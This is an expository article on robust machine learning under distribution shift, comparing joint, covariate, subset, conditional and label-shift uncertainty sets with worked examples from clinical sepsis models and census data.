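# Robust learning when only some covariates, or the label given the covariates, may shift

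## What can change between training and deployment

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a predictive model and the data it is later applied to. Ordinary training assumes no such difference, and accuracy often drops when there is one. With robust learning methods, the developer specifies a set of distributions that might occur in deployment and trains the model to minimize its worst loss over that set. Early methods mostly included every distribution near the training distribution, regardless of which part had shifted. Later methods let only a specified part shift, such as the distribution of patients' ages, or of outcomes among patients with identical records.

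### One sepsis model, several hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial model used at hundreds of US hospitals, scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The usual measure of such a model is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly drawn patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly drawn patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The vendor, Epic Systems, reported an AUC of 0.73 for the first version. *Learning from a Biased Sample* (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, 2022) recounts that an outside team measured 0.63 on records from Michigan Medicine.

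Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 at the University of Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. Each site had fine-tuned the model on its own past patients before switching it on, so these differences remained even after local adjustment, and they don't measure what happens when one fixed model moves between hospitals.

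Some of the difference is in the patients. Sepsis occurred in 2.2% of encounters at MetroHealth and 7.1% at Oregon Health & Science University, and Black patients accounted for 43% of encounters at MetroHealth and 5% in Oregon. Single hospitals can differ just as much. In the eICU database of intensive-care admissions, *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) identifies one hospital whose patients are younger and more often African American than in the database as a whole, and another whose patients are older.

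Similar patients can also have different records. Epic advises hospitals to discard scores from the first hour of care if no complete blood count has come back, because those scores vary too much. Hospitals differ in how fast they draw and process blood, and the rule removed 9.8% of sepsis cases from the analysis at Emory and 30.1% in Michigan. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* describes how new diagnosis codes introduced during the coronavirus pandemic changed the frequencies of codes and the relations among them, and how models trained on older records got worse.

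The outcome given the inputs may also change, so that two patients with identical records face different risks in different hospitals. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trace such changes to measurement error, behaviour, and unrecorded factors whose frequency differs from place to place. An unrecorded factor can have this effect even if the biology is the same everywhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an immune disorder missing from the record raises the risk of sepsis from 10% to 30% among patients with identical records. Their overall risk is 14% where 20% of them have the disorder, and 22% where 60% do. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) states the general result that a change in the distribution of an unrecorded confounder (a variable that influences both inputs and outcome) may change the observed distribution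 of the outcome given the inputs, even if every causal mechanism stays the same.

### Loss, average loss and ordinary training

Write $X$ for the covariates, the inputs from which a model predicts, and $Y$ for the label, the outcome that it predicts. A model $h$ turns a value of $X$ into a prediction $h(X)$. A loss function $\ell(h(X), Y)$ puts a number on the error, such as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, or the squared difference between prediction and outcome. If $P$ is the training distribution of the pair $(X, Y)$, the average loss is $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(h(X), Y)]$. Nobody knows $P$ exactly, so the ordinary way to train, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

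$$\min_h \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(X_i), Y_i).$$

The case for ERM assumes that deployment data also come from $P$. If they come from another distribution $Q$, the change in average loss can be understood by breaking the average up by covariate value. The conditional risk $R_P(x) = \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(h(X), Y) \mid X = x]$ is the expected loss among cases with covariates $x$, and the average loss under $P$ is the mean of $R_P(X)$ over $P$'s distribution of $X$. Under $Q$, it is the mean of $R_Q(X)$ over $Q$'s distribution of $X$. The average loss can rise because $Q$ contains more of the cases that were already hard under $P$, or because cases with the same covariates have become harder.

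Cai and colleagues give an example from US census data. A model trained on data from West Virginia to predict employment was right for 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland. Maryland may have more people of the kinds whose employment is hard to predict, or people with the same demographics may have jobs at different rates in the two states. The accuracy figures are consistent with either explanation. Reweighting the West Virginia data may help in the first case, while the second may call for new labels from Maryland or better covariates.

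### Four kinds of shift

Split the covariates into $X_1$, the part that may shift, and $X_2$, the rest. Any joint distribution then factorises as

$$P(X, Y) = P(X_1)\, P(X_2 \mid X_1)\, P(Y \mid X),$$

and one can describe a shift by the factors that change. Label shift is easier to read off the opposite factorisation, $P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Other names |
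|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$, that is, $P(X_1)$, $P(X_2 \mid X_1)$ or both | $P(Y \mid X)$ | $X$-shift, virtual drift |
| Subset shift | $P(X_1)$ | $P(X_2 \mid X_1)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ | a special case of covariate shift |
| Conditional shift | $P(Y \mid X)$ | $P(X)$, in the pure case | concept shift, concept drift, real drift, posterior shift, $Y \mid X$-shift, conditional-label shift |
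| Label shift | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | target shift, prior probability shift |

*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) illustrates subset shift with image collections drawn mostly from western Europe and the United States. A developer who wants even performance across the world can let the distribution of location, $X_1$, shift while keeping the distribution of everything else given location fixed.

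The choice of $X_1$ needs care because shifting its distribution also shifts whatever correlates with it. Suppose a hospital starts ordering a certain blood test more often. If $X_1$ is the test order and the distribution of everything else given the order stays fixed, the population will also contain more of the patients who typically get the test, who may be older. To change how often the test is ordered without changing the patients, one has to put age and medical history in $X_1$ and the test order in $X_2$, and let $P(X_2 \mid X_1)$ shift. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, tested both versions on a real diagnostic model. The age distribution in the worst case differed markedly from that in the data when all the covariates could shift, but stayed the same when only test ordering could.

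In practice, covariate shift and conditional shift often occur together. Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, analyse an online retailer's model for predicting which customers would stop buying. The retailer trained the model on customers from before its first "buy one, get two free" promotion and applied it to customers who came afterwards. The later customers had different characteristics (covariate shift), and large email discounts, previously associated with a higher chance of leaving, were now associated with a lower one (conditional shift). The AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.676 for a neural network and from 0.736 to 0.686 for boosted decision trees. The evidence for the reversal is somewhat indirect, because Duan and colleagues inferred it by training a second model on later customers and comparing how the discount contributed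 to each model's predictions.

Label shift concerns how common each outcome is overall, whereas conditional-label shift concerns the outcome among cases with the same covariates. Label shift suits problems in which the label causes the covariates. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) gives the example of diseases causing symptoms. An epidemic makes a disease more frequent, but the sick show the same symptoms as before.

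Label shift is easy to confuse with conditional shift because it usually changes $P(Y \mid X)$ too. Suppose a pattern of symptoms is five times as common among patients with sepsis as among those without it, in every hospital. By Bayes' rule, a patient with that pattern has a 10% chance of sepsis in a hospital where 2.2% of patients have it, and a 28% chance where 7.1% do. But under label shift, the change in the overall label frequencies determines the new probability for every record, and it normally changes the mix of records too. Under pure conditional shift, the mix of records stays the same, and the risk may rise for one kind of record while it falls for another.

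Papers use these terms less consistently than the table suggests. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) uses "conditional shift" for a change in $P(X \mid Y)$ with $P(Y)$ fixed, which is nearly the reverse of its meaning here. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) counts any change in the joint distribution as concept drift. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) introduces "conditional probability shift", in which the distribution of the label given some of the features changes, while the distribution of the remaining features given the label and those features stays fixed. Checking which factor an author holds fixed is safer than relying on the name.

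### Uncertainty sets and the worst case

No method can prepare a model for every possible change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) makes the point about concept shift: if the relationship between covariates and labels may change arbitrarily, robustness is impossible. A developer therefore has to say in advance which changes count. An uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}(P)$ is the collection of deployment distributions against which the model should have protection, and distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the model whose worst expected loss over that collection is lowest:

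$$\min_h \ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}(P)} \ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(h(X), Y)].$$

If $\mathcal{U}(P)$ contains only $P$, this is the problem that ERM approximates. Joint DRO lets the whole distribution of $(X, Y)$ change, marginal DRO lets only the distribution of $X$, or of $X_1$, change, and conditional DRO lets only the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ change. For label shift, *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2020) lets only the class frequencies vary. It cites a standard image classifier whose average error on ImageNet is about 24% but whose error on some classes is near 80%, so the classifier would make far more mistakes in a deployment with more pictures from those classes.

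Most of this work uses the likelihood ratio $w = dQ/dP$ to describe how far $Q$ may lie from $P$. The ratio is how many times as probable a case is under $Q$ as under $P$. If patients over 65 make up 20% of the training data and 40% of the deployment population, and nothing else differs, the ratio is 2 for them and 0.75 for everyone else. Multiplying each training loss by its ratio and averaging gives the deployment loss, $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell]$, provided that $Q$ contains no cases that are absent from $P$. This condition can fail. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that emergency-department data cannot reliably predict performance in intensive care, where events occur that an emergency department never records. The ratio depends only on $x$ under covariate shift, only on $x_1$ under subset shift and only on $y$ under label shift. Under pure conditional shift it may depend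 on both $x$ and $y$, but must average 1 at each $x$.

An $f$-divergence combines all these ratios into one distance, $D_f(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_P[f(dQ/dP)]$, where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. Setting $f(z) = z \log z$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is about 0.10 in the over-65s example. A common uncertainty set contains every $Q$ whose divergence from $P$ is at most some radius. If $f$ is zero between two limits and infinite outside them, this set contains every $Q$ whose ratio stays within those limits.

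### Conditional value-at-risk

Duchi and colleagues use an upper bound on the ratio to protect every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the whole, so a smaller $\alpha$ protects smaller groups. No case can be more than $1/\alpha$ times as probable under such a subpopulation $Q$ as under $P$. The worst $Q$ places this maximum weight on the highest losses. Its average loss is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$, which is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the losses.

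CVaR also has a dual formula, which Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000. For a loss $L$ and a threshold $\eta$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \min_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L - \eta)_+\big] \right\},$$

where $(L - \eta)_+$ is the excess of the loss over the threshold, or zero if there is none. Take five equally likely losses, 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8, with $\alpha = 0.4$. Their ordinary average is 4. The worst 40% are 6 and 8, so the CVaR is 7. In the dual formula, a threshold of 6 leaves an excess of 2 on one loss in five, a mean excess of 0.4; dividing by 0.4 gives 1, and adding the threshold gives 7. A threshold of 2 leaves excesses of 1, 4 and 6, with a mean of 2.2, and a total of 7.5. A threshold of 8 gives 8. Every threshold from 3 to 6 reaches the minimum of 7, and none goes below it.

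The formula replaces a search over infinitely many distributions with a search over one number, $\eta$. Training can then minimise over the model and $\eta$ together, and this combined problem is convex if the loss is convex in the model's parameters. The choice of $L$ determines which part of the distribution may shift. Setting $L$ to the individual loss $\ell(h(X), Y)$ gives joint DRO, setting it to the conditional risk at $X$ gives marginal DRO, and setting it to the expected loss given $X_1$ alone protects against subset shift.

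### From the whole distribution to chosen parts

Most work on DRO in the 2010s, including a 2013 paper by Ben-Tal and co-authors, let the joint distribution shift. Exceptions include a 2016 paper by Chen and co-authors, which Subbaswamy and colleagues cite for shifts in the covariates alone. In 2020 Duchi and colleagues introduced marginal DRO over subpopulations and a way to estimate its worst-case loss from ordinary data. They argued that the joint version is often too conservative. They obtained subset shift by treating $X_1$ as the covariates and the pair $(X_2, Y)$ as the outcome. They considered a fixed $P(Y \mid X)$ reasonable where human annotators produce the label from $X$, but doubtful in predicting reoffending, where unrecorded income or location may differ between groups.

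Subbaswamy and colleagues generalised the set in 2021. In their method, the user sorts all the variables, including the label, into those whose distribution must not change, those whose distribution may change given the fixed ones, and those that change only in response to the others. Under covariate shift, the fixed group is empty and all of $X$ may change. The blood-test example needs the finer division. The method evaluates a trained model and does not train a new one.

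Sahoo and colleagues study shifts in the label given the covariates, in work first circulated in 2022 and still under revision in June 2026. Their model of biased sampling puts no limit on how much the covariates can affect who enters the training data, but bounds the effect of anything else by a constant $\Gamma$. They treat the two differently partly because of what an analyst can know. In a health survey, for example, the analyst may know the age and education of the whole population and can reweight the respondents to match, but has no data on how respondents otherwise differ from non-respondents of the same age and education.

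## Whole-joint and structured uncertainty sets compared

### Fixed, shifting and dependent variables

Covariate, subset and conditional shift are all special cases of the three-way division of variables that Subbaswamy and colleagues use. Write $Z$ for the immutable variables, $W$ for the mutable ones, whose distribution given $Z$ may shift, and $V$ for the dependent ones, which are the rest. The training distribution factorises as

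$$P(X, Y) = P(Z)\, P(W \mid Z)\, P(V \mid W, Z),$$

and the uncertainty set contains the distributions that have a different middle factor $Q(W \mid Z)$, within some limit on size, and the same outer factors.

| Shift | $Z$ (fixed) | $W$ (may move) | $V$ (follows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | nothing | $X$ and $Y$ | nothing |
| Covariate | nothing | $X$ | $Y$ |
| Subset | nothing | $X_1$ | $X_2$ and $Y$ |
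| Test ordering, with the same patients | age, medical history | test order | everything else |
| Conditional | $X$ | $Y$ | nothing |
| Label | nothing | $Y$ | $X$ |

To limit the size of the shift, Subbaswamy and colleagues consider subpopulations that make up a share $\alpha$ of the data. Let $s(W, Z)$, a number between 0 and 1, be the chance that a case belongs to the subpopulation. It may not depend on $V$, so cases that differ only in $V$ have the same chance. It must also average $\alpha$ at every value of $Z$, which keeps $P(Z)$ as it was. Write $L$ for the loss on a single case and $\mu(W, Z)$ for its expected value given $W$ and $Z$. The worst average loss is then

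$$\max_{s}\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[s(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{Z}\Big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mu(W,Z) \mid Z\big)\Big].$$

To compute it, one averages the loss over $V$, takes the worst fraction $\alpha$ within each value of $Z$, and averages the results over $Z$. If $Z$ is empty, there is one tail over the whole population, and the dual formula for CVaR needs only one threshold $\eta$. Otherwise it needs a threshold for each value of $Z$, and these are harder to estimate.

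*Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) derives a set of the same form from causal graphs. In its example, doctors prescribe a drug according to age, age also affects the outcome, and only the age distribution differs between countries. A divergence ball around the whole joint distribution would include changes in prescribing and in the drug's effect that nobody expects. Causal methods can restrict the shift to age, but they usually don't limit its size, so they lose accuracy by preparing for populations that will never occur. Singh and colleagues take the intersection of the two sets, so that only age may shift, and only by a bounded amount. They prove that this intersection equals the set in which $P(\text{age})$ moves and everything given age stays fixed, if the data contain every confounder and nothing else in the graph causes the variables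 that shift.

### Why the joint worst case is at least as high

Let $R(X) = \mathbb{E}[L \mid X]$ be the conditional risk. For any threshold $\eta$, the excess $(L - \eta)_+$ is a convex function of $L$, so Jensen's inequality gives

$$(R(X) - \eta)_+ \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[(L - \eta)_+ \mid X\big].$$

Averaging over $X$, dividing by $\alpha$ and adding $\eta$ to both sides gives

$$\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(R(X) - \eta)_+\big] \;\le\; \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L - \eta)_+\big].$$

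This holds for every $\eta$, so minimizing both sides over $\eta$ gives $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R(X)) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)$. The left side is the worst case for marginal DRO, and the right side is the worst case for joint DRO. Marginal DRO averages over the labels at each $x$ before it takes the tail, which removes the extreme losses.

The two are equal if $X$ determines the loss, since then $L = R(X)$. They can also be equal when $X$ does not determine $Y$, so Duchi and colleagues' statement that the joint figure is larger unless $X$ determines $Y$ is slightly too strong. Suppose the covariates identify a fifth of patients whose losses are 8 or 10 with equal probability, while everyone else has a loss of 1. At $\alpha = 0.2$ both figures are 9, because the covariates alone already identify the worst fifth.

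In this example, group membership is the only covariate. Group a makes up 80% of cases, and a classifier gets 25% of them wrong. Group b makes up the other 20%, and the classifier gets 40% of them wrong. The average error is $0.8 \times 25\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 28\%$.

If $\alpha = 0.2$ and only the covariates shift, the worst fifth of the population by conditional risk is group b, so the worst-case error is 40%.

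When the whole joint distribution may shift, the worst-case error is 100%, because errors make up 28% of all cases and a subpopulation of 20% can consist entirely of errors. Group a supplies 20 of every 28 errors, so if that subpopulation is a random sample of the errors, about 71% of it comes from group a. A training method that concentrated on these cases would put most of its weight on group a, which has the lower error rate.

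For conditional shift, keep the groups at 80% and 20% and set $\Gamma = 1.5$, in the sense of Sahoo and colleagues. Within each group, the probability of an outcome may rise to at most 1.5 times its old value or fall to no less than two thirds of it. A group with error rate $e$ then has a worst-case error of

$$\min\left\{\Gamma e,\ 1 - \frac{1-e}{\Gamma}\right\}.$$

The first term limits how common errors can become, and the second limits how rare correct predictions can become. The error rate can rise from 25% to 37.5% in group a and from 40% to 60% in group b, where both limits bind. The weighted average is $0.8 \times 37.5\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 42\%$.

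It would be a mistake to read 40%, 42% and 100% as a ranking of the three sets, because the shifts differ in size. Setting $\alpha = 0.2$ allows a likelihood ratio of up to 5, whereas $\Gamma = 1.5$ allows only 1.5. With equal limits, the figures are:

| What may shift | Ratio between 0 and 5 | Ratio between 2/3 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 28% |
| Covariates | 40% | 29.5% |
| Label given covariates | 100% | 42% |
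| Everything | 100% | 42% |

So in this example the high joint figure comes entirely from letting the labels shift. Joint and conditional sets don't always give the same figure, because a conditional set has to take its share from every group. With $\alpha = 0.3$, for example, the joint figure is 93% and the conditional figure is 87%.

Whether 100% is too pessimistic depends on whether the covariates can predict the errors. If patients in group a have identical covariates and a quarter of them have an unpredictable outcome, no deployment population selected by covariates could consist only of that quarter. Duchi and colleagues compare the joint set to gerrymandering because it protects groups assembled from high observed losses, which may be noise, when the aim was to protect groups with high expected losses. Joint DRO shows the same flaw in their simulated regression problem, where it focuses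 on a noisy majority.

### How joint robustness can return the ordinary classifier

At $\alpha = 0.2$, every classifier with an error above 20% has a joint worst case of 100%, so the criterion cannot distinguish a mediocre classifier from a terrible one. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016, final version 2018), Hu, Niu and colleagues prove that as long as the worst-case error is below 100%, the joint criterion ranks classifiers exactly as the ordinary error does. This result, their first theorem, applies to the 0–1 loss (1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct prediction) and to an uncertainty set of all joint distributions within an $f$-divergence $\delta > 0$ of $P$.

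The proof relies on the 0–1 loss having only two values. Take any reweighting of the cases. Replace the weights of the misclassified cases by their average, and do the same for the correctly classified ones. The total weight on errors stays the same, and because $f$ is convex the divergence does not increase. One can therefore describe a worst reweighting with two numbers, $r_1$ for errors and $r_0$ for correct predictions. For a classifier with ordinary error $p$, the worst-case error is the highest value of $p\,r_1$ subject to

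$$p\,f(r_1) + (1-p)\,f(r_0) \le \delta, \qquad p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_0 = 1.$$

Here the worst-case error depends on the classifier only through $p$, not on which cases it gets wrong. A classifier with a higher $p$ reaches a given worst-case error with milder weights, and the unused part of the allowance $\delta$ can then raise that error further.

For the subpopulation sets, the worst-case error is $\min(p/\alpha, 1)$. Suppose a second classifier gets 30% wrong in both groups, and $\alpha = 0.4$. Under joint DRO, the worst-case error is 70% for the classifier above and 75% for the second, so joint DRO selects the first, as ERM does. Under covariate shift, the worst 40% of the population for the first classifier is all of group b and an equal number from group a, with an error of 32.5%. The second classifier's error stays at 30%, so marginal DRO selects the second.

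Developers usually train with a smooth surrogate such as the logistic or cross-entropy loss, because the 0–1 loss is too hard to optimise. Hu and colleagues' second theorem covers surrogates under strong conditions. It assumes that the training distribution is known exactly, the model may be any measurable function, and $f$ is differentiable. It also assumes that the surrogate treats the classes symmetrically and is classification-calibrated, meaning that minimising its average yields the most probable class at each $x$. Under these conditions, joint DRO also predicts the most probable class under the training distribution, at almost every $x$ with nonzero weight in the worst-case distribution.

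To see why, suppose that it predicted a less probable class at some $x$. This prediction would be optimal only if the worst-case distribution made that class the more probable one. But the predicted class has the lower loss, so moving some weight back to the truly more probable class would raise the average loss without increasing the divergence, which means the distribution was not the worst case. The worst case can therefore bring the class probabilities at $x$ closer together but never reverse their order.

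With finite data and a restricted model, the result is weaker. For a model with a single real-valued output, including a neural network, Hu and colleagues prove that any stationary point (where the gradient is zero) of joint DRO training is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. A steeper loss penalises large errors more sharply, as the exponential loss does compared with the logistic loss. In regression, where the developer usually cares about the same loss in training and in use, this may give real robustness but also sensitivity to outliers. In classification, the steeper loss is, under mild conditions, just another calibrated surrogate for the ordinary error. But two surrogates can give a restricted model different decision boundaries, so this third theorem doesn't imply that joint DRO and ERM always return the same classifier.

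Hu and colleagues trace the problem to the freedom of the weights, since each pair $(x, y)$ can have a weight unrelated to any other. Their remedy is to sort the training data into categories, such as classes, subclasses or places of collection, and let only the frequencies of the categories change. In the notation above, $W$ is the category, $V$ is $(X, Y)$ and $Z$ is empty. With the Pearson divergence, $f(z) = (z-1)^2$, and a small enough $\delta$, the worst-case error is

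$$\text{average error} + \sqrt{\delta} \times \text{standard deviation of the error across categories}.$$

In the two-group example the standard deviation is 6 percentage points, so $\delta = 0.5$ gives 32.2%. The classifier with 30% error in both groups has no spread, so it stays at 30%. This criterion does depend on which cases the classifier gets wrong.

Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight datasets. On the Adult dataset, error under the worst change in class frequencies was 30.4% for both ERM and joint DRO, and 19.1% for the structured method. The structured method had a higher ordinary error, at 18.7%, compared with 15.3% for ERM and 15.4% for joint DRO. On satellite images, the structured method did no better than ERM, and joint DRO was clearly worse than both. Joint DRO had a lower mean worst-case error than ERM on two of the eight datasets. The test favours the structured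 method because it was trained for the same worst case used in the evaluation, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

### The case for joint sets

Using a joint set does not require choosing which part of the distribution may shift. The guarantee holds whatever the cause of the shift, as long as the deployment distribution is within the chosen limit. The guarantee from a structured set holds only if the factors assumed fixed stay fixed.

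Suppose a developer of the two-group classifier assumes covariate shift and certifies a worst-case error of 40%. At a new hospital the groups have the same shares as before, but the outcomes have changed, and the classifier gets 55% wrong in both groups, 15 points above the certified maximum. The joint set at $\alpha = 0.2$ contains this distribution, but its bound of 100% is useless. Errors in group a have become 2.2 times as common, so a smaller joint set that caps the ratio at 2.2 also covers the new hospital, and it gives a more useful bound of 62%.

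Causal assumptions can fail in the same way, and an unrecorded confounder would undermine Singh and colleagues' result. Duchi and colleagues extend their method to allow some unrecorded confounding.

However, a joint set must be large enough to contain both the covariate shift and the conditional shift. Because likelihood ratios multiply, if some records are 3 times as common in deployment and some outcomes given the record are 1.5 times as common, the joint ratio can reach 4.5. A joint set with that limit also includes distributions in which the outcomes alone change by a factor of 4.5. (With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the two parts add.) Sahoo and colleagues use this argument to support conditional sets, in which $\Gamma$ only has to cover differences that the covariates don't explain. They cite an online survey of vaccine uptake that under-represented people without a college education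 by at least 20 percentage points. The limit on a joint set would have to cover that bias as well. They also construct a small example in which joint robustness reverses the order of two predictions.

The choice depends on how much the developer knows. If there is good evidence that human annotators will apply the same labelling rules everywhere, allowing the labels given the covariates to shift reduces accuracy with no benefit. Without that evidence, the developer is better off with a joint set of modest size than with a tight bound based on a guess.

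### Dividing a shift between covariates and labels

When the covariate distribution and $P(Y \mid X)$ both shift, Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Credal Learning*, work out how much each contributes to the total shift. They measure shift by total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They start with a finite list of covariate distributions, such as one per hospital, and a finite list of labellers, such as radiologists, each with their own $P(Y \mid X)$. The uncertainty set contains every pairing of a hospital with a labeller and every mixture of those pairings.

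Two pairings with the same labeller are exactly as far apart as their covariate distributions. Two with the same hospital are as far apart as their labellers' expected disagreement, which is the distance between the two label distributions at $x$, averaged over that hospital's patients. If both differ, the two quantities interact. Let $\eta_X$ be the largest distance between any two covariate distributions, $\eta^*$ the largest expected disagreement in any hospital, and $\bar\eta$ the largest disagreement at any single $x$. The largest distance $D$ between two members of the set satisfies

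$$\max\{\eta_X, \eta^*\} \;\le\; D \;\le\; \eta_X + \min\{\eta^*,\ (1 - \eta_X)\,\bar\eta\}.$$

The factor $1 - \eta_X$ appears because disagreement can add distance only where the two hospitals' patients overlap. Patients outside the overlap already count in full towards the covariate shift.

Venkatesh and colleagues call the interaction a gating effect, because the covariates determine how much of the disagreement shows. Suppose group a makes up 80% of patients in one hospital and 50% in another, so that $\eta_X = 0.3$. Two radiologists disagree on 5% of scans in group a and 40% in group b, so their overall disagreement is 12% in the first hospital and 22.5% in the second. A developer who measured disagreement only in the first hospital would underestimate the disagreement in the second by almost half, even though neither radiologist labels any scan differently there. The formula puts $D$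 between 30% and 52.5%. If each radiologist labels consistently, and the scans within each group are alike in the two hospitals, the exact value is 40.5%, which consists of 30 points of covariate shift and 10.5 points of disagreement on the patients that the hospitals share.

The upper bound can be loose. Venkatesh and colleagues state that it is exact whenever the disagreement is the same at every $x$, but this fails for partial disagreement. If, in the two-hospital example, one radiologist calls any scan positive with probability 50% and the other with probability 70%, the bound is 44%, while the largest actual distance is 31%. In their simulations with 20 covariate distributions and 10 labellers, the bounds always held. When both the covariate distribution and the labeller differed, the upper bound exceeded the true distance by 0.10 on average for labellers who always give the same answer,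 and by 0.17 for labellers whose answers vary at random.

With a single covariate distribution, $D$ equals the highest expected disagreement between any two labellers, which a developer can estimate by having them all label the same cases. For ten labellers, about 375 cases are enough to estimate $D$ to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. If the labellers' answers vary at random, the observed disagreement rate is an upper bound on $D$. The method needs no radius, but the developer has to list the hospitals and labellers, and the guarantee covers only mixtures of those listed. Venkatesh and colleagues have tested the method only on simulated data.

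## Finding out which part of the distribution moves

A developer with labelled data from two sites or periods can estimate which parts of the distribution moved between them. With a single data set, the developer has to use knowledge of how the data arise to decide which parts may move.

### Splitting a drop in performance between two sites

With data from two sites or periods, a sensible order of work is:

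1. Check that every variable has the same definition and source in both.
2. Train a classifier to predict, from the covariates alone, which site a case comes from. The more often it is right, the less the sites overlap and the less one can learn by comparing their outcomes.
3. Split the change in average loss into a part due to the covariates and a part due to the labels given the covariates.
4. Trace the larger part to particular variables or subgroups.
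5. Repair what one can, such as a missing variable or a recording error, and build the uncertainty set around what remains.

With more than two sites, one repeats this for each pair, and the range of results can later help set the size of the uncertainty set.

For the third step, Cai and colleagues start from the fact that the conditional risks $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ are comparable only at covariate values that occur at both sites. If $p$ and $q$ are the covariate densities at the two sites, they define a shared covariate distribution $S$ with density

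$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x) + q(x)},$$

which is high where both densities are high and low where either is low. The change in average loss is then the sum of three differences:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{harder covariates}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{changed } Y \text{ given } X} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{new covariates}}.$$

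The harder-covariates term is large if the cases that the two sites share were already difficult for the model in training. Reweighting may fix this. The changed-label term compares the two sites on the same mix of cases, and if it is large, the model needs new labels or better covariates. The new-covariates term is large if the model does badly on cases that are common in deployment but rare or absent in training, and the natural response is to collect more of those cases.

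No sample from $S$ is available, but reweighting the data with the classifier from step 2 can approximate one. When trained on equal numbers of cases from each site, the classifier estimates the probability that a case comes from deployment, $\pi(x) = q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$. Weighting each training case by $\pi(x)$ and each deployment case by $1 - \pi(x)$, then rescaling the weights in each sample to average 1, makes both samples resemble $S$. A case gets almost no weight if its estimated probability of coming from its own site is near 1. The weighted average losses in the training and deployment samples estimate $\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]$ and $\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]$, and the unweighted average losses estimate the remaining terms.

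In the West Virginia and Maryland example, Cai and colleagues deliberately left education out of the covariates. People in Maryland tend to have more education, and education affects employment, so the omission creates a conditional shift. The decomposition attributed 6.3 percentage points of the drop to changed labels, 0.8 to harder covariates and 1.4 to new covariates, with standard errors of about 1.0, 0.7 and 0.7. A new model trained in West Virginia with education included was 70% accurate in Maryland, up from 61%. The method found the right kind of shift, but an analyst who didn't know the cause would still have to guess that education was missing.

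Cai and colleagues also ran two tests that changed only the ages in the training data. In the first, a model trained only on people up to 25 lost 17 points on the general population, nearly all of it in the new-covariates term. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. In the second test, the training data contained all ages but too many young people. The new-covariates term was again the largest, at 5.2 points, against 2.0 for harder covariates and 0.3 for changed labels, but reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. So a large new-covariates term doesn't always mean that the developer needs new data. The developer can first check whether the training data already contain some of the affected cases.

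The method applies to losses that are averages over single cases. It cannot directly explain a fall in AUC, which depends on pairs of cases.

### Recording a missing variable or hedging against it

An unrecorded factor, like the immune disorder in the sepsis example, can cause conditional shift, and recording it can turn the same change into subset shift. Take patients who all have the same recorded covariates $x$, and let $C$ be a condition that some of them have. The outcome $Y = 1$ has probability 0.2 when $C = 0$ and 0.6 when $C = 1$. If the share with $C = 1$ rises from 25% to 75%, the probability of the outcome given $x$ goes from

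$$0.75 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.30 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.75 \times 0.6 = 0.50.$$

If the data include $C$, and the distribution of everything else given $C$ stays fixed, this is subset shift with $X_1 = C$. If the data don't include $C$, and the distribution of $x$ is unchanged, it is conditional shift.

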